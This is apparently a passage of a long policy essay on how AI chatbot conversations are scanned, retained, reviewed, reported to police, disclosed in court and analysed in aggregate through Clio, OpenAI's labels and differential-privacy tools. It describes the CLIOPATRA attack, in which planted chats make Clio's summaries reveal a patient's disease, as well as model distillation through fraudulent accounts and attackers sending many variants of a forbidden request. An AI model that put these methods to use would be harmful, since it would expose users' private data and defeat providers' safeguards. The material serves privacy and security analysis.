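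The permission lapsed for several months in 2026. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, so the old regulation expired after April 3. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. The companies blamed the European Union for failing to give them legal certainty. But the preamble to the new regulation states that providers can no longer rely on the GDPR alone for such scanning.

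The four companies were thus openly prepared to scan without the permission that lawmakers considered necessary. Few regulators would want to punish a company for finding abused children, so the confidentiality rule was least likely to be enforced when a company had a good reason to break it.

Governments finished adopting a new regulation on July 23. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France objected that the Parliament had excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. It consented anyway so that "alerts can resume", which suggests that some reports had stopped during the gap. The regulation applies until April 3, 2028. Companies must publish how much data they process, how many cases they find and how often their software is wrong, but the first reports are not due until early 2027.

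Negotiators are still working on a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that they have provisionally excluded encrypted messages. According to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), the Parliament's negotiators want companies to search only for known material, only in particular users' messages, and only with a judge's approval. The national governments and the European Commission disagree. The next round of talks is due on December 8, 2026.

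None of this applies to conversations with a chatbot, because the regulation uses the same definition of interpersonal communication, which excludes machines. An AI company therefore does not need the regulation's permission to scan chats and is not bound by its limits. Its position is roughly that of messaging companies before December 2020, when only the GDPR governed their scanning.

### Reporting threats to life

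Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online intermediaries, requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. If a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect such a crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and provide all relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the European police agency.

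This duty covers more crimes than section 138, including a serious beating, because that threatens a person's safety. It also requires only suspicion. A company subject to Article 18 would have to report the man if a reviewer concluded that he probably meant to attack his landlord, but not if the reviewer thought he only wanted an address for a small claims case.

It is less clear that Article 18 applies to chatbots. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. A chatbot that keeps a user's history and uploaded files seems to do this, and the Bundesnetzagentur takes a similar view of messaging services that store users' photos and videos. The company could reply that its main business is generating answers, not hosting them. That argument is weaker for the man's own messages, which he wrote and can reopen. Canadian proposals to make AI companies report dangerous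 users would settle such doubts by naming the companies directly.

The act does not require companies to look for threats. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and the preamble says the act gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. But a company that reviews chats for abuse would have a duty each time it formed a suspicion.

Fines under the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but a regulator will rarely learn that a reviewer had a suspicion and didn't report it unless somebody is later hurt. An unnecessary report is just as hard to detect, because the user may never hear of it. The company should leave the undeclared wages out of any report about the landlord, because they are irrelevant to the threat. If it sends the police the whole conversation instead, Article 18 does not prohibit them from passing the remark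 about wages to the tax office.

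## What AI providers log, who reads it and what they may do with it

Neither American wiretap law nor German telecommunications secrecy clearly covers conversations with a chatbot, so the most specific rules are the ones AI companies write for themselves. These rules vary more between types of customer than between companies. A bank can often get an agreement that the provider will store nothing, while a person with a free account usually accepts that the provider will store conversations for months or years and that staff may read some of them, and at several companies also accepts advertising.

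### What each kind of customer agrees to

Every company in the table also uses conversations to enforce its own rules. The year after each service is the year of the terms.

| Service | Ordinary chats kept | Flagged chats kept | Why staff may read them | Training | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer (2026) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer after a ban, no fixed limit | Abuse, support, legal matters, training | Unless the user opts out | On the Free and Go plans |
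| Claude, consumer (2026) | The same, but up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 | Abuse, or feedback the user sends | Unless the user opts out; flagged chats even then | None |
| Google Gemini, consumer (2025) | 18 months by default | Up to 3 years once a reviewer has read them | Quality and safety | Unless the user turns off saved activity | Chats not used |
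| Microsoft Copilot, consumer (2025) | 18 months by default | As long as Microsoft needs to enforce its agreements | Quality and safety | Unless the user opts out | Yes |
| Meta AI (2025) | As long as Meta needs them | The same | Quality and safety | Yes | Yes, in most countries |
| OpenAI, business software (2026) | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Abuse, support, legal matters | Only if the customer opts in | None |
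| Claude's most capable models, business (2026) | 30 days | Longer | Mainly flagged chats | Only with permission | None |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI (2025) | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Abuse | No | None |

OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors open a consumer's chat for the four reasons in the first row. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

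Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the longer periods in the table for any chat that the company's automated systems flag as breaking its rules. No reviewer has to confirm the flag. If a classifier marked the conversation about the landlord as a threat, and a reviewer decided that the man only wanted to file a small claims case, Anthropic could apparently still keep the text for two years and the score for seven.

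The flag can also override the user's choice about training. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change to training on them unless users opt out. Under a privacy policy clause that ConductAtlas quotes, the company may still use flagged chats from users who have opted out for "model improvement", in order to detect harmful content, enforce its rules or "advance AI safety research". Anthropic's storage page doesn't mention this exception where it promises not to train on these users' chats.

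Using conversations to improve the classifier would probably pass the European compatibility test. Safety research is a much looser category, since it could include training the next chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or studying how people use the product, as Anthropic does with Clio, a system that reports patterns instead of conversations.

Under Google's 2025 terms for Gemini, once a human reviewer had read a chat, Google kept a copy for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Google separated the copy from the user's account and told users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

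### Protecting the company itself

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) contains the broadest permissions. OpenAI may share personal data with governments, "industry peers" or other third parties to protect its own rights or property, to avoid legal liability, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Taken literally, this would let the company tell the tax office about the man's undeclared wages. The GDPR would still limit such a report in Europe, but users elsewhere with similar terms would have to rely mostly on the company's restraint.

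AI companies also watch for rivals who copy their models by asking millions of questions and training on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is probably the closest modern equivalent of the blue box, because the provider is the victim and can find the culprits only by looking for a pattern across many accounts. The judges in *Bubis* would have let the provider report the theft but not unrelated matters in the same conversations, a limit that OpenAI's policy does not include.

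### Advertising without showing advertisers the chat

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses ads partly based on the current chat, even when personalization is off. If the user has turned personalization on, the system can also use past chats and the details ChatGPT remembers about the user. Advertisers see only totals, such as views and clicks.

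This restricts disclosure but hardly restricts use. The man's remark about moving house could bring up an advertisement for a moving company, but the company would not learn his name or what he had written. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, OpenAI's US privacy policy of September 2026 also lets it share limited data with marketing partners for advertising based on people's activity across different services. OpenAI says it does not share chat content for that purpose.

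OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) keep advertisements out of conversations that reveal grief, housing instability, serious financial hardship or urgent legal trouble. The rule is humane, but to follow it the software has to monitor what people write more closely to work out which users are in trouble. If the system treated the lost deposit as an ordinary dispute, the man might see an advertisement for a lawyer, which OpenAI permits in the United States, but he should see no advertisements if it detected housing instability. The promise to keep such information from advertisers matters because a lender would be interested in knowing that a user had been labelled as having unstable housing.

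In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose which advertisements and posts they see on its social networks. It excluded topics such as health, religion and politics, and did not introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Anthropic says Claude remains free of advertising.

### Zero data retention

Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI normally keeps these exchanges in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and has not trained on them by default since March 2023. Approved customers can get zero data retention, though classifiers still check each exchange as it passes through.

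Zero retention has exceptions. Some features, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, can't work without storage, so OpenAI keeps their contents even for these customers. It also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse for human review. With advance written notice, it may withdraw zero retention from a customer for a specific model if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store and read what its classifiers flag.

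Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and offers a similar arrangement, called modified abuse monitoring. An answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), explains that Azure normally keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days but stores none for approved customers. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate if nobody reviews the flagged material. It notifies the customer of suspected abuse, and the customer must respond or risk losing the service. The customer therefore has to investigate, and it knows much more about its own users than Microsoft does but may be reluctant to find them at fault.

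Anthropic decided in 2026 that checking exchanges one at a time was no longer enough. From June 9, it required exchanges with its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable series, to be stored for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each looks like a single failed attempt, and the attack is visible only when software compares them. According to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk if competitors did not follow.

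OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) announced Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the text of its exchanges on its own computers, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the key. Software compares related exchanges and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any suspected misuse. OpenAI can restrict the account on that basis, and the customer can appeal by showing OpenAI the text.

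Anthropic soon announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system sends flags directly to the customer, whose own employees investigate them. The company planned to introduce it in phases from the fall. In the meantime, eligible customers can temporarily return to zero retention for the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

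Under these designs, a provider could act on a conversation without reading it. That protects the contents well, but the provider may suspend a customer because of a label it can't check. A company that employs a novelist and one that employs a would-be attacker might produce the same label. The customer can correct a false alarm only by giving up some of the secrecy it paid for.

### How OpenAI reviews a flagged conversation

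OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes how abuse review works in ChatGPT. Software first searches users' words and behavior for signs of abuse, using classifiers, lists of blocked terms, hashes of known material and models that reason about text.

A trained reviewer then looks at what the software flagged. The reviewer also reads the surrounding conversation and considers the user's behavior over time, which makes the decision more accurate because software can flag an alarming phrase without identifying what the user intends. If the man had earlier asked how to fill in a small claims form, the reviewer would have a good reason to dismiss the alarm. But reading that far back would also expose information the company had no reason to look for, such as his wages.

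The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer examination or find a breach of the rules. If the breach justifies a ban, OpenAI disables the account and may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal, but OpenAI itself decides the appeal. In *Sokol*, by contrast, the California judges required a decision by an impartial tribunal before a bookmaker's telephone could be cut off.

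Staff investigate a small number of cases more thoroughly, using structured criteria to assess the risk and sometimes consulting mental health experts. OpenAI says it tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, a standard that became controversial after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This standard is far narrower than the one in OpenAI's European privacy policy, but it describes current practice, which the company can change more easily than a contract.

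Outsiders can check only the outcomes of this process. A banned user knows about the ban and learns the result of an appeal. A report to the police may surface in court. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Florida case in which this happened, where a man pleaded guilty after OpenAI told the FBI about his threats against a former girlfriend. But OpenAI has not disclosed how often it makes such reports.

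Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many conversations its software flags, how many of those its reviewers dismiss or how often they dismiss a real threat. A researcher who typed invented threats to see whether they led to a ban would break OpenAI's rules and learn nothing about the reviewer's reasoning. Publishing the number of flags, dismissals and successful appeals would let outsiders estimate how often the software is wrong without exposing any conversation.

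### The voice-assistant graders of 2019

In 2019, journalists found that Amazon, Google and Apple were paying people to listen to recordings from voice assistants and grade how well the software understood them. Bloomberg reported in April that some of Amazon's reviewers handled up to 1,000 recordings in a nine-hour shift. The devices sometimes started recording by mistake, so reviewers also heard people who were not speaking to the assistant.

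Two reviewers for Amazon in Romania told Bloomberg they had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. They said they had asked for guidance and been told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that a reviewer for Google had heard a woman in clear distress and that there were no clear guidelines for such cases. AT&T's service observers were in much the same position before 1966.

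If the Romanian reviewers' account is right, Amazon kept quality review strictly separate from acting on what reviewers heard. As a result, someone in danger, or someone with evidence of a crime against her, may have got no help. The reports do not establish what had happened in the room, and a reviewer might hear a recording too late to prevent anything. But the recordings came with an account number and the device's serial number, so Amazon could have found the customer.

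The separation did not protect privacy very well. According to Bloomberg, reviewers shared recordings in an internal chat room when they needed help with an unclear word or found a recording amusing. The rule against intervening therefore prevented the use that was easiest to defend, but did not stop reviewers from sharing recordings for amusement.

Apple suspended its grading in August 2019 and later resumed it only with recordings from users who had agreed. Amazon let customers opt out of human review. These changes addressed the main complaint by reducing the number of people reviewers could overhear, but they did not settle what a reviewer should do after overhearing an assault. An exception for danger to life would have been better, because reviewers could have reported the apparent assault and still ignored the drug deals that Apple's contractors told The Guardian they had overheard.

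### Logs in the hands of courts

A court may override the limits that a provider sets on its own use of logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because the output might show the model reproducing the newspaper's work.

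According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who used the API without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers whose text OpenAI never stored. Many of the people who could no longer delete their conversations were consumers with no part in the dispute. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* describes their anger when they found out.

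OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. It still had to store some data from April to September of that year, which it said only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. This limited how the data could be used, but OpenAI was still keeping conversations that users had asked it to delete.

The newspapers obtained a different set of conversations, drawn from logs that OpenAI had kept in its ordinary business between late 2022 and late 2024. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million of these chats, from which it had removed identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and disclose only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026 because he thought the smaller sample, the removal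 of identifying details and a court order limiting access protected users adequately.

A court order of that kind restricts use more strongly than most of the providers' terms do, because a judge can punish lawyers who misuse the chats. Removing names is less reassuring, because if the man's conversation were in the sample, the landlord's name and the story of the deposit could identify him to anyone who knew about the dispute. The judges had to consider whether the logs were relevant to a copyright case, and OpenAI's original reasons for collecting them made little difference.

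Opponents in a lawsuit can also get a user's chats without a mass order. TechSpot reports that defense lawyers obtained the ChatGPT history of a teenager who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction. It included a question about something his father had said about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer said the messages did not affect the outcome. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, probably an undercount because much evidence never becomes public.

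In the United States, OpenAI requires a warrant before it discloses the content of chats to the government, except in an emergency involving death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). It normally notifies the user first. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, but still a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The warrant rule applies only when officials ask for a conversation, so it does not limit what OpenAI may volunteer.

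### Whether a right to read defeats privilege

Anthropic's reserved right to disclose chats was only one of Rakoff's reasons for rejecting the privilege claim in *Heppner*. He also reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He suggested that the result might have been different if they had, because Claude could then have resembled an expert who assists a lawyer.

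The privacy policy alone is not enough to show that a user's conversations with an AI lack privilege. Email companies also reserve the right to inspect messages, yet American lawyers have exchanged privileged email with their clients for decades. Rakoff's reasoning works only if the AI company is the recipient of the user's words and not their carrier.

A provider's terms matter less for the separate protection of trial preparation, which the Michigan magistrate judge applied to a woman representing herself. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in Colorado reached a similar result in Morgan v. V2X, an employment case whose plaintiff also had no lawyer. But she allowed him to upload the other side's confidential documents only to an AI service whose contract barred the provider from training on them or disclosing them to outsiders, with limited exceptions.

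The Colorado ruling makes a provider's promise legally useful to someone other than its customer. It also favors people who can afford better accounts, because a typical consumer plan would not meet the ruling's condition. Zero data retention would remove Rakoff's objection about confidentiality, but the chatbot would still not be a lawyer. A provider that wanted to help ordinary users could keep its right to look for threats and give up its right to share what it finds for any other purpose.

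### What enforces the promises

Contracts have worked best for customers who can take their business elsewhere. Under Anthropic's storage rule, customers with zero-retention agreements had to give up that protection to use the newest model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that the rule overrode their existing agreements, which is slightly too strong because the agreements still applied to older models. Anthropic then spent the summer consulting more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, and designed a system that lets them keep the data themselves. People with free accounts have no comparable bargaining power, and would find it hard to prove a loss if a reviewer read a chat for the wrong reason.

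The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act for such people when a company breaks its promises. In 2023, it accused Amazon's home-camera company, Ring, of giving employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms, and the company stopped him only after a colleague noticed. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. In another case that year, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over accusations that it had kept children's voice recordings and failed to honor parents' requests to delete them.

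These cases show that the FTC can punish companies for improperly viewing user data and for improperly keeping it. However, the misconduct at Ring took place in 2017, six years before the settlement. The agency's power over deception also depends on what a company has promised, so it is harder to use against a provider that reserves the right to share data "in our sole discretion". The FTC warned in 2024 that a company might act unlawfully if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow new uses of data it already held, which would at least make it harder to drop a restriction retroactively.

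Audits could catch problems sooner. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, Team and Edu as covered by a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but does not list the consumer plans. For this kind of report, an outside auditor tests over a period of months whether a company's security controls work as described. The audit might find that an unauthorized employee could open a chat. It would not normally examine whether an authorized reviewer was right to ban someone, or whether the advertising system used a conversation that it should not have used.

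It can be hard to find out whom to hold responsible. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) found that none of the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek identified who was accountable for responsible AI at the staff, management or board level.

OpenAI and Anthropic record when their staff open conversations, and Anthropic says its reviewers cannot alter the log for its most capable models. Such a log is useful only if someone independent reads it. Anthropic lets eligible organizations add audit logs that show them when its staff have had access, so a bank can check whether anyone has read its conversations, but the man with the lost deposit would have to trust the company.

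## Clio and other systems that report patterns instead of conversations

Users would have less need to trust a provider if its staff never opened their conversations. Providers often want to know about thousands of users at once, such as what they use a chatbot for or which harmless topics the classifiers keep flagging. Software can analyze the conversations and show staff only the results. The Bell System made a similar claim in 1966, when it said meters could rate the sound of a call without anyone hearing the words. Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system that does this for chatbot conversations.

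### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a large random sample of conversations. A small language model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and what language the conversation was in (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). The model is told to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For the man with the lost deposit, it might write that the user wanted help finding a former landlord's address. It would probably omit his remark about undeclared wages, because it describes the main request in at most two sentences.

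A second program turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the descriptions into k groups, each around a central point, where k can be in the thousands. The man's chat might end up in a group with those of other tenants in disputes with their landlords.

Clio next drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the account minimum, one person who asked about the same rare illness every day could make up a whole group.

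For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of 50 descriptions, compares them with 50 from just outside the group, and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Another model rates the summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the group if the rating is too low. Staff see the titles, summaries and counts, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

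### Accuracy and leakage

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, which the researchers attributed partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing convincing examples. When people checked 200 summaries of real conversations, they found the summaries of potentially harmful ones slightly more accurate than the rest, so the lower score may be a poor measure of Clio's accuracy in real use.

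A model rated the privacy of 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organization. After the first summaries, the figure was about 1.5%. No group summary scored 3 or below, where 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

These are good results, but they depend on what the rating model classifies as private. The model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, where the unsafe examples were harmless summaries with invented private details added. That shows it can spot a name or an address, but it might still miss a combination of ordinary facts that identifies one person.

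Clio's mistakes in describing a group are also hard to notice, because nobody reads the chats behind it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that the summaries tend to exaggerate problems, partly because the prompts favor clear descriptions of harm. For example, a summary may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. These flaws are tolerable in a tool that suggests where to look, but Clio's output would be a poor basis for closing someone's account.

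### When staff can trace a group to its users

Anthropic turns off some of these protections when it uses Clio to find people who break its rules. These runs keep the small groups, skip the final privacy check, and let staff link the results to individual accounts.

One such run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them. It also found accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

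Only a few designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may view the conversations in a suspicious group. They work in a secure environment, and Anthropic excludes certain customers, such as trusted organizations with zero data retention. In 2024, the company did not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

These limits mostly restrict who may look. As in ordinary abuse review, they do less to control what a reviewer does with unrelated facts, such as the undeclared wages. The separation also depends on which version of Clio Anthropic chooses to run. It can run either version because it has kept its access to the conversations, unlike Google, which gave up its access to the location data.

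Some safety work can be done without knowing who the users are. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the company's classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a separate model rated that group. The two measures mostly agreed, but the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. If the classifiers also kept flagging tenants who needed a landlord's address for a court case, engineers could see this from the groups and correct it without reading any individual tenant's conversation.

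### Outside researchers and a privacy audit

Anthropic has since opened Clio's results to outsiders and renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work with serious consequences, especially when they wanted legal or financial advice.

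The researchers received only group summaries and counts. Anthropic's staff read every summary first and removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. They mainly held back descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards.

When Anthropic finds rule-breaking in a research run, it gives the group results to its Safeguards team. These results don't identify any accounts, but the team could use them to decide what to search for in a safety run. A research question can therefore lead indirectly to a ban, even though the researchers never learn who the users are.

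Another new use is closer to studying individuals. Anthropic interviews users about AI, and for sessions after March 23, 2026, it may combine a participant's answers with summaries of that person's use of Claude, although it promises on its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that research runs never analyze a specific person's behavior. Combining answers with usage summaries is easier to justify for participants, who choose to be interviewed, than it would be for all users.

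Before publishing the trial's results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists could not identify any users, although they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

### An attack on Clio

An earlier test had a worse result. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they had built. They mixed invented medical chats with real chats from a public collection and assumed that the attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the patient's and to make the group's summary reveal the patient's disease.

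Guessing from the known facts was right 22% of the time. The attack was right as much as 39% of the time when Claude models ran the system. A more cautious version answered only when a summary clearly matched the patient. It named a disease for 17% of the patients and was right every time. With another company's models, it named one for 65% and was almost always right. The attack became much harder as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations, it worked on only 2% of patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

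The privacy check's failure is more troubling. Across the models tested, 163 group summaries revealed a patient's disease, and the rating model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top rating, often because they contained no names and it classed age and gender as common details. Even before any attack, Claude's small model left the disease in 49 of its summaries of the 100 medical chats. The figures from 2024 therefore probably understate how much personal information survives, at least in conversations about health.

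Anthropic thinks someone could plant conversations, but that doing so would be "far out of proportion to the reward", because it announces a sample's dates only after the study and a planted chat would have to be drawn at random from a huge number. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Anthropic's argument is convincing if the attacker is a stranger, but it weakens as more researchers take part. Kairouz also helped develop Google's alternative to Clio, which may explain some of the difference in emphasis.

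### Fixed labels at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details, and classifiers then gave each message labels from fixed lists instead of writing summaries. A Harvard summary quotes the paper's statement that nobody on the research team saw what users had written. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the researchers ran approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

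A label can reveal a patient's disease only if the disease is on the list, so this method leaks less private information than Clio's. But the researchers can find only the patterns they thought to list beforehand. Clio can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody expected, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for building it.

Annamalai and colleagues think a rare combination of labels could still identify someone, since one classifier had 333 labels. They also suggest that planted conversations could push a small group over the threshold of 100. They did not test either idea.

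### How differential privacy works

Clio and OpenAI's system both rely on someone to judge whether the software has removed enough private information. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to limit how much one person's data can change the published result. That limit holds no matter what an attacker already knows.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let M be a program that takes a set of conversations and publishes a result. Let x and x′ be two sets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every collection E of possible results,

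Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a small allowance that can be zero. If ε is close to zero, the program is almost equally likely to publish any given result with or without the extra conversation. A larger ε allows a bigger difference, so it protects privacy less.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many chats mention undeclared wages. The true number is 41 with the man's chat and 40 without it. The company sets δ to zero and ε to 0.69, which makes e^ε equal to 2. It then adds a random whole number to the count. This random number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and the probability keeps halving with each further step from 0.

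| Published count | Probability with his chat | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 40 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 41 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 42 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Including the man's chat in the data changes the probability of any count the company might publish by at most a factor of two. A tax inspector who thought there was an even chance that the chat was included could become at most two-thirds sure after seeing the count. This holds even if the inspector has read the other 40 chats.

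The noise changes the count by 1.33 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 3 nearly useless. The protection also weakens as the company publishes more counts, because the values of ε add up. After ten such counts, the factor of 2 could become 2^10, or 1,024, so the company has to limit the total ε and stop publishing counts when it reaches that limit.

### What the guarantee costs

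Google's Urania applies this idea to a system like Clio. It adds noise when choosing the centers of the groups and when counting the conversations in each group. A model then picks up to five words for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts these words, adds noise, and gives only the most common ones to the model that writes the group's summary. That model doesn't receive the conversations, so it cannot repeat anything from them.

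Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics from an ordinary, Clio-like system it still captured. The total values of ε below come from adding up the parts of the program:

| Total ε | Share of topics captured |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest of the four private settings to about 300 at the strictest. Lowering ε from 17 to 14 removed only 11% of the summaries but more than a third of the topics, so the noise seems to drop whole subjects, probably the less common ones. The summaries also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the ordinary system put the chat under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

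The formal guarantee is weak even at the strictest setting, because an ε of 5 allows a factor of about 148, but the actual leakage is usually well below the bound. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε at 25, which allows a factor of about 72 billion, the diseases they extracted with Claude models were correct 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε at 50, they were correct 65% of the time.

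*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, achieved a far stronger guarantee. It used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images, and nobody looked at any of the prompts or pictures. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. Random sampling probably helped, because a conversation with a small chance of selection has little influence on the outcome. The researchers still obtained about 800 usable groups, from floor plans to pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores, but the noise prevented them from comparing the wording of prompts precisely.

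*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to protect privacy with less loss of accuracy, for companies that know what they want to ask. Analysts first list their questions. The system then sorts the conversations into categories that suit those questions and publishes an artificial table. No row describes a real conversation, but the table roughly preserves the statistics, including which categories occur together. On one public collection, the system answered factual questions with an accuracy 12.7 percentage points higher, on average, than the best earlier method.

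Urania and the image study both protect one conversation at a time. If the man had ten chats about his landlord, the guarantee would be much weaker for all ten together than for any one of them. Protecting everything a user has written would require adding more noise or using less of each user's data. Differential privacy also covers only what the system publishes. Google still has the original conversations, and its other rules govern who may read them.

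### Looking for one dangerous user

Differential privacy cannot help a company find a man who is planning to attack his landlord. It makes the published result almost the same whether or not his chat is in the data, so a result that exposed him would break the guarantee. Clio's research version has a similar limit because it drops small groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

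Group results can still improve the rules for such cases. If thousands of people ask for a private person's home address and most mention a court claim, the company could teach its chatbot to explain how to serve legal papers. If many mention revenge, it could make the chatbot more cautious or hire more reviewers. The company could make either decision without knowing who the users were.

Protecting this landlord requires a classifier that examines the man's chat, a record of which account it came from, and probably a person to read it. A company that keeps logs for this purpose could also use them to trace the other users in the groups.

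## Tumbler Ridge and the reporting of AI users to the police

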